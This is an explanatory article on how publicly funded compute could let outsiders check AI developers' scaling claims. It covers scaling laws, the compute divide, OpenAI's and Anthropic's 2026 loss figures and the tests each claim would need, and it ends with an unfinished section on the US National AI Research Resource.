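# Public compute access for independent verification of frontier scaling claims

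## Scaling claims and the proposal to check them with public compute

A scaling claim is an AI developer's statement about how a model's performance changes, or will change, as the developer trains it with more computing power. Forecasters use such claims to project what future systems will do, and regulators have relied on them too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, that required companies to report on any model trained with more than 1e26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Such a threshold makes sense only if the amount of computing is a fair guide to what a model can do, and the companies hold most of the evidence on that point. Since 2020, a number of researchers have argued that governments should pay for computing power, known as public compute,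 that outsiders could use to test the claims.

### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a large amount of text, and its parameters shift gradually so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for completing them well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication). For pretraining, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Pretraining a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2e22 FLOP.

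*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper, recommends counting only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe that part of training and because the total would otherwise need recounting after every round of fine-tuning. This convention excludes reinforcement learning, but developers now make scaling claims about that too.

The usual yardstick for pretraining is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that relates loss to compute. A simple version is:

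L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C FLOP. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows.

The formula is a shorter form of L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q, which *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, traces to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. In the longer form, too few parameters (N) and too little data (D) each add to the loss. If the developer always splits the compute budget between parameters and data in the best proportion, both terms fall at the same rate, with α = pq/(p + q), and can be combined into one.

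Suppose, with invented but realistic values, that E is 1.70, A is 1,000 and α is 0.15. At 1e22 FLOP the loss is 2.20, of which 0.50 is removable. Ten times as much compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the loss falls to 2.05 at 1e23 FLOP, 1.95 at 1e24 and 1.83 at 1e26. Each tenfold increase cuts the removable part by the same percentage, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time.

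Developers typically fit E, A and α to a scaling series, a set of runs with the same recipe (data mixture, architecture, settings and code) at increasing amounts of compute. They then use the fit to predict the loss of a much larger run. The public mostly wants to know other things, such as how well the model will write software, and Sastry and colleagues caution that scaling laws do not always predict performance on individual tasks as well as they predict loss.

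### Three kinds of check

An outsider who doubts a published curve can do one of three things about it, at very different prices.

Reanalysis needs the least compute. An outsider uses an ordinary computer to refit the formula to the developer's published losses and compute figures. This can show that the stated E, A and α do not follow from the stated data, or that quite different values would fit nearly as well. One team tried this on the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. According to Li and colleagues, the team could not recover the published formula and found the paper's claims inconsistent with its own description of the setup. Reanalysis cannot show whether the data are correct, and it is possible only when data are available. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 17 provided scores or saved models and 19 provided analysis code.

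To replicate a scaling claim at smaller scale, an outsider trains a new series of models with the developer's recipe, or something close to it, at budgets available to a university or a public program, and checks whether the losses fall on the claimed curve. This tests the data as well as the arithmetic. It can also show how much the curve depends on details of the recipe. Two well-known papers, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how fast the amount of data should grow with the size of the model. A later team reproduced both results with 16 training runs by changing the learning-rate schedule, the way of counting parameters and a few other training settings. A small series cannot by itself establish that the curve continues at larger scales, because errors grow with the distance of the extrapolation. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated beyond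 its data, and most of the studies they surveyed had trained no model larger than a billion parameters.

Full-scale replication means repeating the large run with the same recipe and compute. Without access to the developer's records, this is the only way to find out whether the largest run matched the prediction from the small ones. It costs far more than the alternatives, and each run gives only one point on the curve. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. If the outsider's model performs worse, the developer can reply that the outsider got the recipe wrong, and nobody can settle the dispute unless the recipe is public.

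Developers are publishing less about how they train their models. According to United Nations University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the developers that no longer publish the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for some of their most compute-intensive models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, adds that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. Those estimates provide a value for C in the formula but do not help anyone repeat the training run.

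### The 2020 proposal

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made the fullest early case for using public compute to check developers. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop and had 59 authors, a fair number of them employees of OpenAI and Google. It defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can bear on, and made ten recommendations for getting more such claims from AI developers and helping others assess them. The tenth recommendation is public compute. The report mainly addressed claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, so applying its argument to scaling partly extends it.

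Brundage and colleagues began with how computing power is distributed. Checking a claim about a large system may take a lot of compute. If it does, the people who own the compute determine which claims anyone can check. The paper granted in a footnote that running a model takes less compute than training it, so a checker will not always need as much as the developer. But some models were already too large to run on a single machine, and a checker might have to run a model many times to learn anything about it. Brundage and colleagues therefore made what they called the "conservative assumption" that more compute would help.

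The authors also wanted the checks to be independent. Most of the large machines were in industry, and many academics had moved there partly to use them. The authors wanted governments to provide compute to "financially disinterested parties such as academics". Companies do donate computing time to universities, but the authors thought these donations would depend on how well the donor's business was doing.

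They gave four examples of what the recipients might do:

- build open-source alternatives to commercial systems;
- run copies of commercial models on their own machines, which can uncover problems that testing by remote access misses;
- use AI systems to search automatically for failures and hidden biases in other AI systems;
- repeat a developer's training to verify how much compute it really takes.

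Checking stated compute requirements matters most for scaling claims, because compute is the horizontal axis of a scaling curve. In 2020 there was no standard way to measure it. Developers mixed number formats of different precision, combined different kinds of chips and started from pretrained models, each of which makes the total harder to determine. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed that developers agree on how to count compute, and that outsiders use public compute to replicate the training and so "verify or undermine" the stated figure.

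The invented curve from earlier illustrates what such a replication would have to detect. Suppose a developer reports a loss of 2.02 at 1e23 FLOP but actually used twice that much compute. An outsider who follows the recipe with the stated 1e23 FLOP should get a loss of 2.05. That difference of about 0.035 would show that the recipe is half as efficient as advertised, but a slightly different data mixture could easily produce the same difference. The accounting problem also remains, because 15 of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed omit how operations or parameters were counted, a choice that can change the fitted law.

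The authors recommended that government funding bodies "substantially increase" their support for academic computing, whether through cloud credits, bulk purchases or machines of their own. They left the amount of compute and the terms of access to future research, and conceded in a footnote that the sums might be large enough to weigh against other public spending. This is the proposal's weak point for scaling claims, because a full replication needs about as much compute as the original run. In 2020 that was no great obstacle. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, cite an estimate of around $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of that year, which is well within the reach of a national science budget. Since then, the proposal has had to cover much larger runs.

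Brundage and colleagues warned that narrow properties are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about, that nobody may bother to check a checkable claim, and that a powerful company may carry on even after a check goes against it. The first warning applies to scaling claims. The claim that a particular recipe reaches a particular loss at a given amount of compute is narrow enough to test, but no single experiment can test whether more compute will keep producing more capable systems.

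### From checking claims to the compute divide

In the same month as the report, experts at Stanford called for a "National Research Cloud" that would give academics affordable computing and access to government data. They were concerned about who gets to take part in AI research. John Etchemendy of Stanford told Axios in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that at a college in a state like Kansas, "there's no way for you to ...". The campaign contributed to what became the National AI Research Resource, the main US program of this kind.

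In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning took off. They called the growing gap between large firms and less prestigious universities the "compute divide" and attributed it to unequal access to computing power.

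*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) connected this line of work to older work on verification. In its dataset of about 650 notable models, academic labs produced around 65% of the most compute-intensive ones in the early 2010s and roughly 10% in the early 2020s. In self-supervised training, the kind used in pretraining, the largest model from an academically led team had used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest.

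Besiroglu and colleagues then argued that as compute-intensive research moves into companies, outsiders examine less of it. Developers test their own systems, but market pressure to do it well is weak when customers and regulators cannot judge the risks, and being first to market may be more profitable than being thorough. Academics are more independent and more willing to publish unflattering results. They also share more code. Among 94 papers that introduced new models, all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The move of research into companies is well documented. The decline in outside scrutiny is a plausible inference, since the study measured who trains large models and who releases code, but not how often anyone checks developers' claims.

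General works on AI policy mention the argument only briefly. Sastry and colleagues list less research on "verifying companies' claims" as one possible effect of the divide, alongside a shortage of professors to train new researchers. A submission to Britain's *Future of compute review* also included better scrutiny of commercial research among the benefits of academic compute, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) repeats the point, citing Besiroglu's group. This repetition should not count for too much, because ten of the 2024 computing power paper's 19 authors had also signed the 2020 report, as had Besiroglu. The evidence that has accumulated shows only that the divide exists. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, identified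 none from academia. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips on which most AI runs) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Some members of this circle came to think that providing compute was an indirect way to get scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the US program to offer access to large models that companies had already trained, through an interface that lets researchers query and adapt a model without downloading it. They estimated that one study of bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of computing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023) told the British government that access to existing models might be a more direct way to hold developers to account than a national computing resource. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and calls for third parties to verify safety and security claims through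 "deep, secure access to non-public information". Access is surely the better way to check most claims about how a model behaves. But a scaling claim concerns a relation between many models, most of which the developer never releases, and querying the finished product yields only one data point.

### Objections and replies

Two institutes that study the social effects of technology opposed the plan for a US program early on. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) told the government's task force that only the large technology companies could build and maintain computing on this scale in the short or medium term, so the program would have to rent from them. The institutes argued that researchers would also work inside the companies' software environments, which shape what research gets done, and that public money would entrench the power it was supposed to balance. Meredith Whittaker,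 a cofounder of AI Now, described the plan to FedScoop as "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech".

An additional problem for verification is that an academic could end up testing a developer's claim on cloud credits from the developer's owner. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and Sastry and colleagues note that most major developers of large models either belong to one of these companies or have a partnership with one.

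Supporters of the research cloud answered in The Hill that credits would serve the short term while the government built public machines for the long term. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) compare public programs in several countries and show that governments can provide compute directly, as Britain does with Isambard-AI. They recommend shielding such programs from industry lobbying, using procurement to bring in new suppliers and attaching conditions to access. They also admit that a few firms, above all Nvidia, dominate the supply of chips, so that much of the money reaches powerful companies whether governments buy credits or build machines. The objection about market power therefore largely stands. Public ownership is still a decent answer to the concern about independence, because a developer has no hold over a tester who works on a publicly owned machine, whoever sold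 the chips.

Other critics fear that public compute will spread dangerous capabilities. Sastry and colleagues point out that subsidized AI development carries the same risks as any other, and that in other sciences poorly supervised grants have paid for unjustifiably risky work. The common reply is to vet larger awards more closely, as GovAI proposed to the US planners. Anderljung and colleagues would allow access to risky models only through a monitored interface.

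How much this matters depends on the kind of check. Reanalysis produces no model, and a small scaling series produces models weaker than many that anyone can already download, but full-scale replication creates a second frontier model. The tester could publish the loss and withhold the model, but that would conflict with another idea Davies and Vipra raise for making public compute serve the public, which is that users should share the models they train.

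Finally, the money may do more good elsewhere. AI Now Institute and Data & Society asked what else hundreds of millions of dollars could buy, and suggested scholarships for underrepresented students and research on AI in its social setting. Even if a program buys the compute, little of it may go to verification. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that academics value novelty and prestige. Repeating a company's training run offers little of either. Davies and Vipra heard in interviews that most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters of chips, and they warn that programs may keep serving the people who already know how to use them. Besiroglu and colleagues propose steering public compute toward work that industry neglects, and they list scrutiny of large models first. An ordinary competition for computing time will not do that on its own, so a government that wanted scaling claims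 tested would probably have to reserve a share of the compute for testing them.

A public compute program would also have to find people able to use it. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, finds that having industry co-authors still made a difference after controlling for funding, credit and compute. One plausible reason is that these co-authors bring engineering know-how, although industry researchers may also choose more ambitious projects. Large clusters need dedicated staff, and university machine-learning researchers often work alone or in small teams.

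## What developers claim about scaling, and what would test each claim

A public program that set aside compute for testing scaling claims would have to choose which claims to test, and they differ widely in what a test requires. Most fall into five types:

- loss falls predictably as training compute grows;
- the developer predicted a large run's result from small runs;
- reinforcement learning makes models more capable at a given loss;
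- better algorithms now contribute more than additional compute;
- a particular model took a stated amount of compute.

An outsider can test some of these claims with only the developer's numbers. Others require checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters), the recipe and training data, or enough compute to train new models. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures of a kind developers rarely share. These provide recent examples of every type of claim except the prediction, for which the best example dates from 2023.

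### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. He published them anyway because he wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure and to agree on limits, stated partly in terms of loss, that none would cross until they could monitor their models better.

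OpenAI calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which means that they typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model of November 2026 at 0.732, which convert to 47% and 48%.

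The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI keeps it out of the training data. Private code is a sensible choice because public code gets copied around the web and ends up in training sets, where a model can memorize it. But nobody outside the company can run the test. The set is also small, as OpenAI admits, and contains only code. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. One version of the worry is that recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on text in general.

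Outsiders can examine that worry using models with public parameters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov computed the loss of the base models behind 19 such systems on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of text. That is moderately reassuring about OpenAI's use of code, although OpenAI may have shifted its data mixture more than those models' developers did.

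More seriously, OpenAI plotted loss against date and gave no compute figure for any of the 13 models. Raschka welcomed the data but said he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. On the invented curve used earlier, loss falls from 2.05 to 1.95 when compute rises from 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP. A developer who stayed at 1e23 FLOP but found a training recipe ten times as efficient would get the same improvement, and a chart by date would look identical. OpenAI's figures therefore show that its base models got better at predicting its code, but not how much of the improvement came from compute.

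### Why the fall steepened in 2026

Researchers at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is imprecise because the fit estimates two slopes and a breakpoint from about a dozen points. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

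The speedup could have come from human research rather than from AI systems accelerating the research that produces them. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements made by people, and then trained larger models on compute it already had. The flat stretch before the break fits this explanation well. According to thezvi, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ratio of seven therefore reflects that slow period as much as the fast one after it.

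OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have distorted the early part of the curve. One concern thezvi mentions is that the published figures do not correct for this switch. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the newer models look worse than they are. Correcting for this would make the earlier decline steeper and the break smaller. The correction could not remove the fast decline within 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

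The published losses are not enough to distinguish gw's account from faster research. Knowing the training compute of each of the 13 models would help a great deal. An outsider could fit a curve to the models up to GPT-5.2 and check whether the later ones fall on it, which would mean OpenAI had mainly trained with more compute, or well below it, which would mean the recipe had improved. This reanalysis would need no public compute. The result would still be rough, because the 13 models do not share a recipe and so are not a proper scaling series. Everyone would also have to trust OpenAI's numbers. A checkpoint for each model would remove part of that reliance, because outsiders could then measure the loss on text they chose themselves.

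Testing whether loss falls as the formula predicts when only compute changes would require a replication, with the recipe, the training data and enough compute to train a series of models at different scales.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. According to 机器之心, the curve starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and falls to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 have losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

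Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not the figures that might suggest Anthropic was far ahead. The data matter because some text is easier to predict, and the units matter because tokenizers divide text differently. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token. Another company's tokenizer cuts the same passage into 400 smaller tokens, and its model averages 0.50. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the two models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, had warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's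 models seem closer to any fixed limit.

Dividing total loss by the number of characters solves the problem of units, and Ivanov made this kind of correction for his 19 models. Solving the problem of different texts requires running both companies' models on the same text, which takes checkpoints and a small amount of compute.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves have only loosely similar shapes. According to Techkoll, METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years before. A comparison of endpoints supports this, since Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. The rate roughly doubled, but that estimate relies on models that Anthropic has not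 released, and different endpoints would give a different ratio.

Kaplan also objects to a limit on loss because developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not buy a model for its loss. They could, for example, change how the learning rate declines at the end of training or add a second training objective. Ivanov gives an extreme example in a footnote, where a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity however capable it is. A developer that misreports its loss today would presumably want to look better than it is, but under a limit it would want to look worse. A checkpoint alone would not reveal this, so an outsider would also need enough of the training recipe to see whether the developer had raised the loss on purpose.

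### Predicting a large run from small ones

The best-known advance prediction is in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss by fitting a formula of the kind given earlier to runs that used the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It said it made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and that the final loss on a held-out portion of its internal code was very close to the prediction. OpenAI also reported predicting how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, based on models with at most a thousandth of the compute.

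The horizontal axis of the 2023 chart showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which OpenAI never gave. Readers could still see how far the extrapolation reached in relative terms, which is more useful for judging a scaling law than the dates in the 2026 release.

Outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it made the prediction before the result was known, rather than fitting a curve afterwards. They also could not know how many other predictions the company had made. A developer that forecasts the outcomes of 20 runs and publishes only the forecast that came true has shown very little. Developers could easily fix both problems by depositing every forecast with a third party before the run finishes, together with the small-run results behind it. Anybody could then redo the fit and compare it with the reported final loss. Confirming that loss would require the final checkpoint. Only testing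 whether the method works as well for someone else would require the recipe and a frontier-scale amount of compute.

In a post quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki makes the looser prediction that "further transformative capabilities" will come once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured, a developer at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Loss is easy to check, but the prediction about capabilities is hard to test because Pachocki says he does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Without a list written in advance, almost any impressive new result could count as confirming the prediction.

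### More capability at the same loss

Kaplan's main argument against relying on loss is that it misses what happens after pretraining. The evidence is a set of models with nearly equal losses and very different scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. These are the figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's scale) | AECI score |
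|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5's loss and score are both clearly lower than o3's. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

The comparison within each company is persuasive evidence that something other than pretraining loss raised the scores, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long chains of reasoning all arrived within the same few months. An index built on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration in that period. Epoch AI suggests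 that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, so the apparent size of the gain may depend on which tasks an index contains.

Ivanov measured the effect from outside by fitting a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and the finished model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, improved by 13.3 points a year over a similar period, so about half of the progress came without any improvement in loss. The work cost very little because he trained no models. His main hardware problem was that one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not fit on his machine. But the release date in his formula stands in for everything that improved apart from loss, including reinforcement learning,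 better data for the later stages of training and longer reasoning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

METR expected the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss to show up in general measures of capability, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index has a matching break. Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in token use for a while and mainly in loss later, the indexes could rise steadily throughout. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

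An outsider could test this claim with checkpoints of the base and finished models. They would run the finished models with the same cap on output length, then raise the cap and measure how much each model improves. This requires computing time but no training.

Some developers also make claims about how capability grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" for its model MAI-Thinking-1 on mathematics, programming and software-repair benchmarks. Log-linear means that the score follows a + b·log(steps), so each tenfold increase in training steps adds the same number of points. This cannot continue indefinitely when the score is a percentage of problems solved. To replicate the climb, an outsider would need the starting checkpoint, the training settings, and the tasks and automatic graders that produced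 the rewards. The tasks may be the hardest to obtain. Anthropic runs thousands of separate task environments, according to 机器之心. An outsider who built different ones would be testing a different training recipe.

The timing of reinforcement learning at each company may also matter. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still in use in late 2026, observes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The author asks why both changes should not have the same cause, the start of large-scale reinforcement learning. Figures for how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning on each model would help answer this, but neither company has published them.

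### Algorithms and compute

Kaplan also claims that rapid algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability, and that a model's total training compute is now a much weaker guide to its abilities than its loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 1e26 FLOP. But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. His claim is therefore about the compute used in one training run. A company with little compute for experiments might never find the better algorithms.

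Some outside evidence supports Kaplan's claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data to examine why Anthropic's progress had sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, quotes its finding that the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". This finding is narrower than Kaplan's claim, because compute could have kept growing at its old pace and contributed a good deal to progress while something else caused the speed-up. dprkay is not sure whether the finding rules out a one-time jump in compute with the first of the larger Mythos models.

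METR's judgment deserves weight because METR is an outside group that saw the data, but other researchers cannot check its reasoning or replicate its findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers. In one place, an Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the speed-up appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

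A direct test would compare an old recipe with a new one at the same compute. If the new recipe is worth a multiplier m, its loss at C FLOP equals the old recipe's loss at m·C FLOP:

L_new(C) = L_old(m·C)

On the invented curve, a recipe with m = 3 would lower the loss at 1e23 FLOP from 2.05 to 2.00. An outsider with both recipes and their data could train two small scaling series and estimate m from the distance between the curves. If m were larger than the factor by which the developer's training compute grew over the same period, algorithms would have contributed more than compute. Of all these tests, this is about the best use of a modest public budget, provided that m stays similar as runs get larger. But new recipes are among the things developers guard most closely. Without them, outsiders can only measure how much published recipes have improved, and the secret ones may have improved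 faster.

### Models trained with less than 1e26 FLOP

On the same day as Kaplan's article, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made an unusually concrete claim about compute. He wrote that people tend to overestimate what the company's models take to train, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement to Kaplan. Anthropic had made similar claims about individual models before. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, wrote that the company told him Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model.

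The figure matters because 1e26 FLOP is also the threshold in two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as 机器之心 notes. A developer might want to appear below the threshold to avoid regulation, but that is not an obvious motive here because Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 1e25 FLOP.

The wording leaves much open. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, which makes it broader than the pretraining-only count in some policy proposals. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish wrote "most" of the models, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic continues to train old base models and trains some models on the outputs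 of larger ones. If so, a model's total depends on whether it includes the earlier training and the larger model's compute. This is a version of the accounting problem that Brundage and colleagues raised in 2020.

Outside estimates are a poor check on a statement like this. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3e26 FLOP. After the announcement he revised his assumptions about model size and data, which now give about 7e25 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The revision was a reasonable response to new information, but an estimate adjusted to fit a claim cannot confirm it.

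Anthropic's records could confirm its claim to have used less than 1e26 FLOP. Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, so an auditor with the cluster's logs and an agreed rule for what counts could calculate the total without training anything. Replication is a much weaker test of this claim. If an outsider followed the recipe and reached the same loss with less than 1e26 FLOP, that would show that the stated amount was enough, but not how much Anthropic had used.

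The table lists what each type of claim requires, with the checks that involve no training separated from those that do.

| Claim | Example | Checks without training | Checks with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls predictably with compute | OpenAI's 13 losses; Anthropic's loss curve | Loss and compute figures for each model; checkpoints to confirm the losses on a common text | Recipe, data and compute for a scaling series; frontier-scale compute to test the top of the curve |
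| Small runs predicted a large run's result | GPT-4 in 2023 | Forecast deposited in advance, small-run results and final loss; final checkpoint to confirm the loss | Recipe, data and frontier-scale compute |
| Reinforcement learning adds capability at a given loss | GPT-4o, o1 and o3; MAI-Thinking-1 | Base and finished checkpoints, run with equal limits on output length | Starting checkpoint, tasks, graders, settings and compute for reinforcement learning runs of several lengths |
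| Algorithms contribute more than compute | Kaplan on Anthropic's progress | Loss and compute figures for successive models, which give a rough answer | Old and new recipes, their data and compute for two small scaling series |
| A model took a stated amount of compute | Most 2026 Claude models under 1e26 FLOP | Chip type, running time and utilization from the developer's logs; a rule for what counts | Recipe, data and as much compute as the developer states, which shows only that the amount is sufficient |

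## Public compute for AI research in the United States

An American academic who wanted to train models to test a scaling claim would probably apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). This federal program gives researchers time on AI chips, along with data, software and access to commercial models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, leads it. NAIRR has enough computing power for the small scaling series described above. But NSF did not set it up to check developers' claims, and some of the companies that contribute to it make the claims an academic would be testing.

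### From task force to pilot

Congress ordered the planning of a National AI Research Resource in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NSF, the law required a task force with equal numbers of experts from government, universities and private organizations. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute that had called for a national research cloud, and Andrew Moore, who ran the AI business at Google Cloud. The task force's final report, in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

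The October 2023 executive order that set the 1e26 FLOP reporting threshold also required a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot on January 24, 2024, as Jacob Taylor of the American Institute of Physics reported. Federal agencies offered time on machines they already had, and companies donated credits, chip time and software. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but NSF has kept it going and is turning it into a permanent program.

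*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. Neither number measures how much compute a typical team received.

### The machines and their capacity

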